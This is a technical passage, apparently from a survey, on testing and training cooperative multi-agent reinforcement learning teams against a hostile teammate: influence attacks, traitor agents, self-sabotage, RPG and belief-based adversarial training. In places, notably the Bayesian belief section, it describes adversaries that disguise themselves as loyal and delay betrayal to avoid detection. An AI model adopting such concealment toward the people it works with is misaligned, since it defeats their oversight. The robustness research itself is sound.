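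Suppose a teammate has three possible actions with predicted probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the oracle proposes the second. The distance is $0.6 + 0.7 + 0.1 = 1.4$, so the influence reward is −1.4. If the adversary changes its behaviour and the probabilities become 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the distance falls to 0.6 and the reward rises to −0.6. The adversary needs the oracle only during training and afterwards acts on its own observations.

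Li and colleagues tested AMI on teams trained with MAPPO, always giving the adversary control of the first agent. In simulation, they used six StarCraft battles and six tasks in which each agent controls some of a single robot's joints. AMI did better than all competing attacks in 10 of the 12 tasks, averaged over five seeds. In a StarCraft battle of ten against eleven, the adversary split its allies into groups that reached the enemy at different times, and the allies spread their fire over many targets instead of killing one enemy at a time.

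The clearest sign of influence came from ten small wheeled robots that had learned to gather in one place. The adversary's reward was the distance between the robots. Under AMI, one of the other robots left the group and joined the hostile one, whereas under the competing attacks the hostile robot drove away and the others gathered as usual. Over ten trials per method with real robots, AMI's average score was 5.43 higher than the best competitor's. The competing attacks' behaviour resembles self-sabotage, a failure discussed in the next section. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) set out to prevent it in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*.

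### Adding a traitor to a complete team

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *CuDA2*, added hostile agents to a team instead of replacing its members. In one setting, six trained marines in StarCraft fight six enemy marines and win almost every battle. Chen and colleagues put one, two or three traitors on the team's side. The traitors can't shoot the trained marines, but they can bump into them and disturb their formation. The team still starts with all six trained marines, so a defeat can't be due to replacing one of them.

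The basic reward is again the negative of the team's reward. Chen and colleagues found that traitors learn slowly from it, because it is hard to tell how their own movements affect the team's results. They therefore added a curiosity bonus for pushing the trained marines into unfamiliar positions. They measured unfamiliarity with random network distillation, in which one network with random, fixed weights turns the marines' coordinates into a list of numbers and a second network learns to predict that list. The prediction error $\Phi(s)$ is small for positions that appeared often in the second network's training and large for new ones.

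A bonus can distract an agent from its real goal. A traitor that received $\Phi(s)$ at every step might collect unusual positions even when these didn't hurt the team. Chen and colleagues instead pay the discounted change in unfamiliarity, $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$, and set $\Phi$ to zero at the end of an episode. Over an episode of $K$ steps, the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{K-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^K\Phi(s_K) - \Phi(s_0) = -\Phi(s_0).$$

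The total bonus depends only on the starting state, which the traitor can't affect, so the bonus may speed up learning without changing which policy is best. AMI's influence reward has no such guarantee, and a large $\lambda$ can favour an adversary that sways its teammates without harming the team much.

The comparison included traitors that stood still, traitors that moved at random, and traitors trained on the negated reward alone. The last group tended to run away. Traitors that also received the curiosity bonus collided with the marines early in the battle, then moved back and forth at the edge of the marines' sight. Chen and colleagues report win rates only as curves over five runs. Win rates dropped further with more traitors, and CuDA2's advantage over the negated reward alone was clearest with two or three traitors.

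These experiments isolate interference better than a takeover does. But the squad has an extra member that its policies never trained with, so the results don't show how the original six would do if one of them turned hostile.

### Lost help and active harm

Peng and colleagues object that AMI doesn't show why the team fails. The other agents may fail because the adversary influences them or simply because they have lost an ally. In Peng and colleagues' own experiments, making one agent of a cooperative team act at random was enough to greatly raise the failure rate. The StarCraft results of Lin and colleagues support this objection.

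Some of the AMI paper's evidence that the adversary influences its teammates is stronger than the rest. A robot that leaves its group to join the adversary has clearly reacted to it. Unfocused fire in a StarCraft battle is weaker evidence, because a squad might also coordinate badly when a unit is missing. The paper compares AMI only with other trained attacks, so the results show that AMI is a stronger attack but not how much of the damage comes from influence.

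Peng and colleagues avoid the problem by training neutral agents that belong to neither side. With neutral marines acting as adversaries, an eight-marine team's win rate fell from 95% to 8%, and a mixed ten-unit team's fell from 96% to 0%. Neither team lost a member to the adversary, so trained interference alone can apparently defeat a team. But the table with these results compares only attack and no attack, so it doesn't show how much the win rate would have fallen if the neutral units had just stood in the way or wandered about.

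For a takeover, the removal baseline separates the two effects. If $J_{\text{clean}}$ is the clean return, $J_{\text{removed}}$ the return without the teammate's help, and $J_{\text{adv}}$ the return against the trained adversary, then

$$J_{\text{clean}} - J_{\text{adv}} = \underbrace{(J_{\text{clean}} - J_{\text{removed}})}_{\text{lost help}} + \underbrace{(J_{\text{removed}} - J_{\text{adv}})}_{\text{active harm}}.$$

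How much of the team's loss counts as lost help depends on how the tester removes the teammate. An absent agent takes up no space, while an idle one may block a corridor or draw enemy fire away from its allies. A random agent sometimes helps by accident and sometimes gets in the way. Removing the agent entirely gives the cleanest measure of lost help, and a tester can report the idle and random results next to it. The baseline also varies a lot between tasks. In a simulated penalty shootout, Gleave and colleagues found that goalkeepers that moved at random or not at all won up to 30% to 50% of the time, although such opponents almost never won in the study's other contests.

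### An upper bound on the worst-case return

A trained adversary is only one of the adversaries that the tester permits. Whatever policy $\hat\pi$ the training produces,

$$J(\pi_{-v}, \hat\pi) \;\ge\; \min_{\hat\pi_v \in \hat\Pi} J(\pi_{-v}, \hat\pi_v).$$

The team's return against a trained adversary is thus an upper bound on its worst-case return. Suppose an operator requires a return of at least 10 whatever the hostile agent does. One adversary that holds the team to 9, measured over enough episodes to rule out chance, shows that the team doesn't meet the requirement. If the best adversary from 100 training runs holds the team to 12, the team may still fail the requirement, because the runs may have missed a stronger adversary.

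In practice, training can fail to find the strongest adversary. In a sumo contest between simulated humanoids, Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries that won 62% and 45% of their games against two of the victims. Ordinary trained opponents did better against the same victims, so training had failed to find stronger policies that already existed. In most of AMI's 12 tasks, an adversary trained only on the original reward did worse on that reward than AMI, so it had not found the best policy either. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, the adversary with a penalty did slightly more damage than the one that optimised the team's return directly, though the difference of 0.04 may be chance.

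A tester should therefore try several training methods, along with the idle and random policies, and keep the lowest return that any of them produces. Scripted adversaries alone are a weak test. *Learning to Contest* (2026) audits cooperative policies by training new defectors to exploit them, and a higher score means the defector profits more. Policies trained only with a static adversary scored between 1.8 and 2.2, while those trained with a learning adversary scored about 1.2 to 1.5.

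Comparing two teams is risky because training may not find the strongest adversary against each. Suppose the best adversaries found reduce team A's score to 9 and team B's to 12, but the true worst cases are 8.5 and 7. Team B would appear more robust when it is actually less robust, because its adversary was poorly trained. Giving both teams the same number of runs and training steps makes the comparison fairer, but it may still be harder to train an effective adversary against one team, even if that team is no more robust.

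To certify a team, a tester needs a lower bound on its worst-case return. One way to get this bound is to let the adversary see everything, including the full state and its teammates' memory, and solve the resulting problem exactly. Extra information can't weaken the best adversary, so the team's true worst-case return is at least as high as the return in this solution. This calculation is feasible for a small grid with simple policies but not for a StarCraft squad with neural networks. Gleave and colleagues accepted a method without formal guarantees for a similar reason, since the verification methods available to them worked only in simple environments.

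### A worked example

Suppose the foraging team of four has a clean return of 20, and its operator requires a return of at least 10 when any one member is hostile. The tester trains five adversaries for each position and measures everything over 500 new episodes. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Hostile agent | Absent | Idle | Random | Best trained adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 11 |
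| 2 | 17 | 17 | 16 | 9 |
| 3 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 15 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 7 |

If single-episode returns have a standard deviation of 5, each average has a standard error of about 0.22. A difference of 1 between two averages is then about three times its own standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The team's lowest return is 7, when agent 4 is hostile, so it fails the requirement. But training the adversary adds little, because the team earns only 8 when agent 4 is absent. Of the 13-point fall, 12 points come from losing agent 4's help and 1 from the harm it actively does. Agent 4 may have the highest level, in which case the others can't lift most of the food without it. To check this, the tester could train three new agents on the same task without agent 4. If they also earn about 8, the team probably needs another strong forager more than it needs better policies. If they earn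 15, the original three could have done much better without agent 4 but had learned to rely on it too heavily.

The team's return falls by only 3 when agent 2 is absent, but by another 8 when it is hostile. It may be blocking the others' paths, or standing next to food as if to help and then refusing to lift it. The tester could hide agent 2's movements from its teammates, much as Gleave and colleagues hid the fallen blocker from the runner. If the return rises from 9 to nearly 17, most of the harm came from how the teammates reacted to what they saw.

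For agent 3, the best trained adversary holds the team to 15, but random actions bring it down to 14. The 15 therefore reflects a failure of the training rather than a strength of the team, and the tester should train that adversary again. Since the specification permits random actions, the upper bound for agent 3 is 14. For agent 1, the team earns 11 against the best adversary found, which is above the required 10, but the tester might still find an adversary that brings it below 10 with more seeds or another training method.

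## Adversaries that only refuse to cooperate

An adversary that earns the negative of the team's reward can often do well by simply stopping the task. This is a legitimate result if the tester wants to know how much damage is possible, but it is much less useful for finding faults in the team's policies or training the team to do better, because the team has no good response to some ways of stopping the task.

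Suppose two cooks share a kitchen so narrow that both have to walk around the counter in the same direction. One cook follows a fixed policy, and an adversary controls the other. Each entry in this invented table is the number of soups they serve.

| | Partner walks clockwise | Partner walks counterclockwise | Partner blocks the plates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook walks clockwise | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Cook walks counterclockwise | 2 | 10 | 0 |

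If the cook always walks clockwise, the most damaging partner blocks the plates. The cook then serves nothing, as it would have with the other policy. The score of 0 therefore gives no information about this particular cook, and training against the blocker can't improve the cook. A partner that walks counterclockwise does less damage but exposes a weakness that the cook can fix. If the cook picked its direction at random, it would average 6 soups with either walking partner.

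Lauffer and colleagues call it self-sabotage when an agent acts against its own incentive in the underlying game because training gave it another objective. In the kitchen, that incentive is to serve soup.

### Sabotage in diversity training

Researchers who wanted a varied set of partners for training or testing had already run into the same problem. Several of their methods reward a policy for scoring well in self-play, where it plays with a copy of itself, and badly in cross-play, where it plays with a different policy. A low cross-play score is supposed to mean that the two policies follow different conventions.

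Cui, Lupu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi*, found that an agent trained to score badly with another agent can learn to sabotage the game. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players see each other's cards but not their own and give hints about which cards to play. In a quarter of its training games, their baseline agent played with an existing agent and received an inverted reward. It learned to recognise when it wasn't playing with itself, and then played to lose. Depending on the partner, it played between 1.14 and 2.36 cards per game that were unplayable given the information it had.

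Their own method, ADVERSITY, hides the partner's identity. At every step of training, it draws the next partner at random and reinterprets the game so far as if that partner had made all the earlier moves, so the agent can't reserve bad moves for unfamiliar partners. Plays of known-unplayable cards fell to at most 0.10 per game, about the rate of ordinary mistakes. The agents also cooperated better with third parties. An agent trained to differ from a bot that prefers hints about rank scored about 20 of 25 points with a bot that prefers hints about colour, while the equivalent agent trained with the baseline method scored about 1.

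*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) calls these recognition signals handshakes and proposes another remedy, CoMeDi. According to *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for research on unfamiliar teammates, CoMeDi also trains each new policy in situations where conventions partly clash and rewards it for staying cooperative there. This seems to help only partly. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) measured sabotage in a simple movement task where agents could end the game early by leaving the arena. Its own method produced fewer of these exits in cross-play than CoMeDi, and far fewer than LIPO, which minimises cross-play returns without any such safeguard.

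Lauffer and colleagues give a small game in which hiding the partner's identity can't help. The two players choose once, at the same time, so neither sees any behaviour by which to recognise the other.

| | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | −1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −1 | 0.9 | 1 |

Suppose a method searches for two pairs of policies and scores each pair by its self-play return minus a quarter of its cross-play return. The pairs (A, C) and (B, F) earn 1 in self-play and 0 in cross-play, so each scores 1. The pairs (A, D) and (B, E) earn 0.9 in self-play and −1 in cross-play, so each scores 1.15 and the method selects them. But D is worse than C whatever the other player does, and E is worse than F. Selecting D and E lowers the self-play return solely to make cross-play worse.

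### Requiring the adversary to suit some partner

Lauffer and colleagues propose to restrict the adversary instead of disguising its partner. Their rationality-preserving policy optimisation (RPO) keeps the adversarial goal but accepts only policies that would be a best response to at least one possible partner. For a taken-over teammate $v$, this becomes

$$\min_{\hat\pi_v} J(\pi_{-v}, \hat\pi_v) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat\pi_v \in \mathrm{BR}(\pi'_{-v}) \ \text{ for some } \pi'_{-v},$$

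where $\mathrm{BR}(\pi'_{-v})$ is the set of best responses to $\pi'_{-v}$, judged by the team's return. These imagined partners don't have to resemble the fixed team.

In the kitchen, walking counterclockwise is the best response to a cook who does the same, so it satisfies the constraint. Blocking the plates is never a best response in this table, so the worst permitted partner for the clockwise cook is the counterclockwise one, and the cook scores 2 instead of 0. The cook can raise that score by changing its policy.

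In a two-player zero-sum game, the constraint does not weaken the adversary. The adversary's payoff is the negative of the victim's, so the policy that hurts the victim most is also a best response to the victim, and the victim can serve as the partner that the constraint requires. The constraint matters in the kitchen because under it the adversary is evaluated by the soup reward, which the two cooks share.

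### Rational policy gradient

The constraint is hard to impose directly because a tester would have to search over all possible partners to check it. Rational policy gradient (RPG) avoids this search by training the adversary only to cooperate and adding another agent, the manipulator, that chooses what the adversary learns to cooperate with. To attack a fixed policy, RPG repeats the following steps.

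1. **Copy the adversary.** The copy lets the manipulator see what its influence would do before the real adversary changes.
2. **Train the copy with the manipulator.** The manipulator takes the fixed cook's place. The copy takes one or more gradient steps towards a higher shared return in this practice game.
3. **Pair the copy with the fixed cook.** The algorithm records how much the two earn together.
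4. **Update the manipulator.** It changes its policy in the direction that would have made the updated copy earn less with the fixed cook.
5. **Update the real adversary.** It takes an ordinary step towards cooperating with the new manipulator.

With $\theta_A$ and $\theta_M$ for the network weights of the adversary and the manipulator, and a single practice step, the two gradients are

$$\theta_A' = \theta_A + \alpha\,\nabla_{\theta_A} J(\theta_A, \theta_M), \qquad \theta_M \leftarrow \theta_M - \beta\,\nabla_{\theta_M} J(\theta_A', \pi_{\text{cook}}).$$

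The manipulator never plays with the fixed cook, so $\theta_M$ affects the second return only through $\theta_A'$. Differentiating that return with respect to $\theta_M$ therefore requires differentiating through the adversary's learning step, a technique called opponent shaping.

The kitchen is small enough that we can work through one round by hand if we ignore blocking. Suppose the adversary walks clockwise with probability $x$ and the manipulator with probability $m$. Together they serve $10 - 8x - 8m + 16xm$ soups on average, so the adversary's gradient is $8(2m - 1)$. With a step size of 0.01, the adversary's copy moves to $x' = x + 0.08(2m-1)$ and would then serve $2 + 8x'$ soups with the clockwise cook. This number increases with $m$ at a rate of 1.28, so the manipulator lowers $m$. If both start at 0.5 and the manipulator's step size is 0.1, $m$ falls to 0.372 and the adversary's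 next step takes $x$ to about 0.48. Over many rounds, the manipulator gets the adversary to walk counterclockwise.

With this manipulator, the adversary earns 0 for blocking and at least 2 for walking in either direction, so its own gradient always pushes it away from blocking. After training, the tester discards the manipulator and keeps the adversary.

A neural-network adversary that has practised only with the manipulator may behave erratically with the fixed cook, and the manipulator could exploit this by making the practice games as different as possible from games with the fixed cook. Lauffer and colleagues therefore give the adversary a small share of training with the fixed cook, in which it also tries to cooperate, and call this partner-play. Partner-play weights between 0.05 and 0.2 worked in their experiments with several policies at once. Too large a weight leaves the manipulator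 with no influence.

### Results in Overcooked and STORM

Lauffer and colleagues first used RPG to find weaknesses in finished policies. In Overcooked's smallest kitchen, they attacked a policy that earned 240 in self-play. RPG found an adversary that cut this to 4.6 by walking counterclockwise, because the victim relied on both cooks circling clockwise. The table for the kitchen example above simplifies this result. The search isn't reliable, though. According to an earlier version of the paper, only two of five runs found a weakness, with returns of 4.6 and 15.1.

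Lauffer and colleagues also tested RPG in STORM, a grid on which two agents pick up red and green coins. When the agents interact, the game draws one coin from each agent's collection and gives both agents a reward of 1 if the colours match. For the attacks, they hid each agent's position from its partner, so that a policy couldn't react to where its partner went. They used three adversaries. The first minimised the victim's return without restriction, and the second did so through RPG. The third used RPG to maximise regret, the gap between the return a better-suited partner gets with the adversary and the return the victim gets.

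| Victim's training | Return at end of training | Unrestricted adversary | RPG, lowest return | RPG, highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Adversarial training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial training with RPG | 0.65 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Regret-based training (PAIRED) | 0.13 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| PAIRED with RPG | 0.93 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Diversity training with RPG | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.25 |

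The unrestricted adversary collected no coins, so every victim scored 0, whether its policy was good or bad. The regret-based attack clearly separated good policies from bad ones. It also showed that the other RPG attack, which was supposed to find the lowest return, had failed to do so. That attack left the self-play policy at 0.96, although it could have found a partner that held the policy to 0.16.

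The table also shows how robust each method was. Ordinary adversarial training, in which victim and adversary learn together, left the victim with nothing because its partner never let it earn a reward. With RPG, the victim kept at least 0.72 against both restricted attacks. PAIRED with RPG did better still, and its return in training was only slightly below that of self-play. In the simple matching game that Lauffer and colleagues use to introduce RPO, training with RPG settled on an even mixture of the two conventions, but only if the manipulator looked enough learning steps ahead. With a short lookahead, the policies kept changing in response to each other.

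For producing varied partners, the scores from Overcooked's smallest kitchen need some interpretation.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity training without a safeguard | 240 | 1.25 |
| CoMeDi | 220 | 2 |
| Diversity training with RPG | 240 | 240 |

Judged by cross-play scores, RPG produced no variety in this kitchen and the other two methods produced a lot. But the other two methods' agents scored low by standing in front of the plate dispenser. Lauffer and colleagues conclude that this kitchen offers very little genuine diversity. That is hard to reconcile with the counterclockwise adversary, which clashed almost completely with a fixed policy in the same kitchen. The results probably differ because agents trained together with RPG learned to adapt to each other, whereas the fixed policy hadn't.

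Results in STORM support this explanation. When agents could see each other, diversity training with RPG led one to prefer red coins and the other green. In cross-play, they first collected different colours, then adapted to the mismatch by picking up a matching coin for part of the reward. CoMeDi's agents drove the cross-play return to zero. When Lauffer and colleagues added a corner square that reduces both agents' reward by 0.1 for every step either spends there, CoMeDi's agents stood in it during cross-play, while RPG's avoided it. The ability to adapt would also explain the low 0.25 for diversity training with RPG in the table of attacks, where agents couldn't see their partners.

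Diversity training took about twice as long as ordinary training, and adding RPG slowed it by about another factor of three. The gradients through another agent's learning are noisy, so estimating them takes large batches of games. Lauffer and colleagues also have no proof that RPG always ends with a policy that satisfies the constraint.

### Sabotage that the constraint allows

A policy can satisfy the constraint and still sabotage the team. The cook in the table couldn't block the plates, but a cook in the real game can. If a partner blocks them for the whole game, the team serves nothing, whatever the other agent does. Every policy, including blocking, is then a best response to that partner and so satisfies the constraint.

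Requiring an adversary to be a best response to some partner doesn't rule out handshakes either. An adversary could cooperate perfectly with one particular partner and block the plates as soon as it notices anyone else. It would still be a best response to that partner, since the blocking never happens in their games together. *ROTATE* (2025) proves a closely related point about methods that generate difficult teammates. Requiring a teammate to be competent from the start of the game doesn't remove its incentive to sabotage in states that come up later. ROTATE therefore looks for teammates that maximise the trained agent's regret but bounds their competence in every state visited during training.

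RPG probably works better than the definition alone suggests. A manipulator that blocks everything gives the adversary no reward to learn from, so it doesn't teach the adversary to block. Partner-play also rewards the adversary for cooperating with the victim. The lack of blocking in the experiments is therefore stronger evidence for the training procedure than for the constraint.

### Odd partners and hostile ones

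For a takeover test, the constraint excludes some of the behaviour the tester is looking for. If an attacker wants the restaurant to fail, so that its real payoff is $-R$, the game is zero-sum and blocking the plates is rational, even though it would be foolish for a cook trying to serve soup. RPO leaves this attack out of the search, so the clockwise cook's score of 2 would falsely reassure someone worried about sabotage.

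Self-sabotage can also be informative. Suppose the cook can also fetch plates from a back shelf, which takes longer. It then serves 4 soups with a partner who walks in either direction and 3 with a partner who blocks the dispenser. Blocking is still never the best way to get soups served, so RPO excludes it. A cook trained only with rational partners has no reason to use the shelf, because choosing a direction at random guarantees 6. When a hostile partner blocks the dispenser, this cook serves nothing, although it could have served 3 by using the shelf.

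Rahman, Cui and Stone (2023), in *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*, define a concept that helps describe this difference. A coverage set contains a best response to every possible partner, and it is minimum if removing any member would leave some partner without one. In the original kitchen, the two walking directions form such a set. The blocker requires no additional policy because every response to it is equally bad. Once the cook can use the back shelf, the set needs a third policy only because of the blocker.

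The L-BRDiv algorithm trains pairs of policies so that each member earns more with its intended partner than with a partner from another pair. In one task, two agents earn 10 for meeting at either of two corners of a grid, 8 for meeting at either of the other two, and 6 if one goes to a 10-point corner and the other to an 8-point corner. L-BRDiv found all four conventions, while methods that reward low cross-play returns missed some because the conventions were too compatible with each other.

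Rahman and colleagues argue that training shouldn't rule out self-sabotaging partners, because real teammates may behave that way. Cui and colleagues disagree, saying that adapting to saboteurs isn't a goal. The disagreement is mostly about who the partners will be. Cui and colleagues' view is reasonable for an agent that will work with strangers who want the task to succeed, but not for a takeover test. Rahman and colleagues didn't test their own view, because they prevented self-sabotage by removing information about the teammate from the agents' observations. They list discouraging self-sabotage as future work.

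A tester can leave the adversary unrestricted and still find out whether its attack exposes a fault. After training the adversary, the tester freezes it and trains a new policy for the rest of the team against it. In the original kitchen, the best reply to the blocker earns 0, the same as the fixed cook, so the attack exposes no fault. With the back shelf, the best reply earns 3. The gap between the best reply and the fixed cook is an upper limit on what better policies could recover, because the new policy is trained against this one adversary, while a deployed team must first identify what it faces.

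| Question | Adversary | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| How far can a hostile teammate lower the return? | Unrestricted | Return under attack with the clean return and the removal baseline |
| Does the team cope with a capable partner that has different habits? | Trained with RPG | Return with that partner and the clean return |
| Could another team policy have done better against this attack? | Any trained adversary, now frozen | Returns of the fixed team and of a newly trained reply |
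| Do low cross-play scores come from sabotage? | The partners in question | How often they make moves that are bad with every partner |

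## Training the team against one learned adversary

An adversary that exposes a team's weakness can also help remove it. In adversarial training, the adversary keeps learning to make the team fail while the team adjusts its policies to lose less. The aim is to raise the team's worst-case return without lowering its clean return much.

### The objective and the training loop

Adversarial training puts a search for the best team around the takeover test's search for the most damaging adversary:

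$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{v}\ \min_{\hat\pi_v}\ J(\pi_{-v}, \hat\pi_v).$$

This max-min objective ignores the clean return. A team could do well on it with policies so cautious that it earns little even when everyone is loyal, so most designs also include games without a takeover. If a takeover happens in a share $q$ of the training games and hits each of the $N$ agents equally often, the team maximises

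$$(1-q)\,J(\pi) + \frac{q}{N}\sum_{v=1}^{N}\min_{\hat\pi_v} J(\pi_{-v},\hat\pi_v).$$

A small change in $q$ can switch the team from complete trust to complete caution. In the corridor game, only the waiting teammate can turn hostile. A carrier that always goes left earns 8 with a loyal teammate and 0 with a hostile one, so it averages $8(1-q)$. A carrier that goes left a third of the time earns 4 with either teammate. Always going left is best if $q$ is below one half, and the cautious mixture is best if $q$ is above it.

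A typical training round has four steps.

1. The trainer draws the types for a batch of games. In their work on Byzantine-robust teams, Li and colleagues leave everyone loyal in half of the games and hand over one randomly chosen agent in the rest.
2. The loyal agents play with the team's current policies, and the adversary controls the hostile agent.
3. The adversary takes a learning step towards a lower team return.
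4. The loyal agents take a learning step towards a higher one. The taken-over agent's own policy learns nothing from that game because it didn't choose the actions.

After many rounds, the trainer freezes the team. Li and colleagues keep the version that performs best against the training adversary without losing return when no teammate is taken over. They then train a new adversary against that version to test it.

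### Small changes by every teammate

M3DDPG, a method from 2019, prepares each agent for teammates who all act slightly against it. It builds on MADDPG, in which every agent has its own critic that sees the actions of the whole team. While agent $i$ learns, M3DDPG shifts the other agents' actions a little in the direction that lowers agent $i$'s value the most. An exact search for the worst shift would be expensive, so the method treats the critic as a straight line near the current actions. If no action can shift by more than $\epsilon$, this gives

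$$\min_{\lVert\delta_j\rVert\le\epsilon} Q_i(s,a_i,\mathbf a_{-i}+\delta)\ \approx\ Q_i(s,\mathbf a)-\epsilon\sum_{j\ne i}\lVert\nabla_{a_j}Q_i(s,\mathbf a)\rVert.$$

Suppose agent $i$ has three teammates and its value changes by 2 for each unit of change in any one teammate's action. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the worst shift lowers its value by $0.1 \times 3 \times 2 = 0.6$. The agent therefore learns to prefer situations in which its value depends less on its teammates' exact actions.

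This should help with imprecise partners, but a teammate that deserts has changed its behaviour completely. Li and colleagues found that allies trained with M3DDPG still followed a hostile unit out of a StarCraft battle, as did allies trained with plain MADDPG. Raising $\epsilon$ did not solve the problem. At large values, every agent was training against a whole team of opponents, so the team failed to learn the task even without an attack. Li and colleagues therefore used the largest $\epsilon$ that preserved the team's full return when there was no attack.

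M3DDPG may have done poorly in these comparisons partly because of the tasks. Its designers intended it for continuous actions such as forces, which can change by a small amount. A StarCraft unit either attacks or doesn't, so Li and colleagues had to apply the shift to the action probabilities instead.

### Replacing a share of the team

Phan and colleagues took the opposite approach in 2020 and gave the adversary full control of some agents. Their method, ARTS, replaces a fixed share of the team with hostile agents, called antagonists, in every training game. They tried shares of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

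In a team of eight with four antagonists, each loyal agent could face 35 different groups of antagonists. ARTS trains one loyal and one hostile policy for each agent, 16 in total, and mixes them at random, rather than training a separate adversary for every group. Only the antagonists can tell who is on which side. Both sides learn after every game.

The tests used a simulated factory with a five-by-five grid of machines. Each agent had to complete four tasks at particular machines before it could leave through an exit, and the score was the share of loyal agents that finished. When at least three quarters of the agents were hostile, teams trained without antagonists never got more than half of their loyal agents through. Teams trained with antagonists as three quarters of the agents did much better in these tests. In the eight-agent factory, however, this training made them worse at working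 with ordinary cooperative agents. The antagonists had learned to approach other agents and block their way, and the loyal agents had responded by keeping away from everyone.

The best share of antagonists depends on the task. In *Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Value Decomposition*, Phan, Belzner and colleagues (2021) found that training without antagonists worked better on average than training with half the team hostile in a four-agent factory, but worse in a 16-agent factory. Their method, RADAR, avoids choosing a fixed share by drawing a new one between 0 and 1 for every phase of ten games. It updates the loyal agents in one phase and the antagonists in the next.

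A changing number of loyal agents makes it harder to assign credit, because many critics need a fixed team size. RADAR uses a simple sum instead. If $D$ is the set of loyal agents in a game and $G$ their return, the individual values learn to satisfy

$$\sum_{i\in D} Q_i \approx \frac{|D|}{N}\,\mathbb{E}[G].$$

Games with many loyal agents usually produce higher returns, so the factor $|D|/N$ keeps them from dominating the training. A second sum, with the sign reversed, trains the antagonists.

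Phan and colleagues compared RADAR with M3DDPG and three ordinary cooperative methods in two factories and two versions of Predator-Prey, with 20 training runs per method. RADAR had the best worst-case score in three of the four tasks, and the ordinary methods roughly matched it in the smaller Predator-Prey task. M3DDPG came last in every task. When half the team consisted of unfamiliar cooperative partners, RADAR was slightly behind the ordinary methods in three tasks and ahead in the 16-agent factory. It may have been behind because it rarely trains in a fully loyal team. The published pseudocode rounds the number of antagonists up, which would leave almost no games without an antagonist.

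Each worst-case score is a team's lowest result on a set of test agents that Phan and colleagues prepared in advance, without searching for that team's weaknesses. Using the same set for every team makes the comparison consistent, but an adversary trained against a particular team would probably do more damage. The hostile test agents also came from versions of RADAR with fixed shares of antagonists, so they probably resembled RADAR's own training opponents more than anything the other teams had seen.

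### Acting on a belief about who is hostile

The factory agents kept away from everyone because they couldn't tell which agents were hostile. Li and colleagues therefore give each agent a running estimate of which ones are. In the game theory terms they use, an *ex ante* policy is the best one on average over the prior $p(\theta)$, while an *ex interim* policy is the best one for agent $i$'s current belief $p(\theta \mid h_i)$.

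In a matrix game from the experiments, two agents play 100 rounds. In one state, they score if they choose the same action, and in the other, they score if they choose different actions. A loyal pair can agree on a convention and score every time. A hostile partner who knows the convention can break it every time, and the best defence is then to choose at random, which scores in about 50 rounds. An agent that treats every partner alike has to give up one of these results, but one that learns from the first few rounds can keep the convention with a loyal partner and randomise with a hostile one.

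The belief follows Bayes' rule. Suppose agent 1 of the foraging team is loyal and is next to a food item too heavy to lift without agent 3's help. Under the training mix of Li and colleagues, the probability that nobody is hostile is 0.5, and each of the four agents is hostile with probability 0.125. Agent 1 can rule itself out, so it puts the probability that agent 3 is hostile at $0.125/0.875$, or one in seven.

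Agent 3 now walks away. In this invented example, a loyal agent does this 10% of the time and the adversary 60% of the time. The other agents do nothing informative.

| Who is hostile | Prior weight | Probability of agent 3's move | Product | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.333 |
| Agent 2 | 0.125 | 0.1 | 0.0125 | 0.083 |
| Agent 3 | 0.125 | 0.6 | 0.075 | 0.500 |
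| Agent 4 | 0.125 | 0.1 | 0.0125 | 0.083 |

Each new belief is its product divided by the sum of all four products, which is 0.15. If agent 3 walks away again and the probabilities are the same, the belief that it is hostile rises to 0.857.

Suppose waiting for agent 3 earns 4 if it is loyal and 0 if it is hostile, while collecting a small item alone earns 1.5. At the start, waiting is worth $4 \times 6/7 \approx 3.4$ on average. After the first departure it is worth 2, so agent 1 should still wait. After the second it is worth about 0.6, so agent 1 should collect the small item instead. If agent 1 never updated its belief about agent 3, it would keep waiting.

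To calculate this exactly, an agent would need to know its teammates' policies and the adversary's, which it doesn't have after training. Li and colleagues replace the calculation with a belief network. This is a recurrent network, meaning that it carries a memory from step to step, and it turns an agent's observations into a probability that each teammate is hostile. During training, the true types are known, and the network minimises the cross-entropy loss

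$$-\theta_j\log p_j-(1-\theta_j)\log(1-p_j)$$

for each teammate $j$, where $p_j$ is the estimated probability that $j$ is hostile. If the estimate is 0.857, the loss is 0.15 for a hostile teammate and 1.95 for a loyal one, so the network pays heavily for confident mistakes.

Li and colleagues prove that, as time goes to infinity, the ex interim policy does at least as well as the ex ante policy against the worst adversary. The proof requires a finite number of types, a prior that gives each type some probability, and beliefs that converge to the truth. The last condition is hard to meet when the adversary chooses its own behaviour. If the adversary walked away only as often as a loyal agent does, the belief in the example would stay at one in seven. The adversary does no damage while it behaves exactly like a loyal agent, but it could wait to betray the team until doing so would do the most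 damage. A StarCraft battle may also end before the belief converges.

The two kinds of policy also differ less than you would expect from their names, because an ex ante policy can depend on the history too. Against a fixed adversary, the best ex ante policy already responds to each history that can occur as if it had applied Bayes' rule. The belief network therefore adds no information beyond the history, but it can make the right response easier to learn.

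### A fast adversary and a slow team

The complete method is called EIR-MAPPO, short for *ex interim* robust MAPPO. Its updates for agent $i$ follow the gradients

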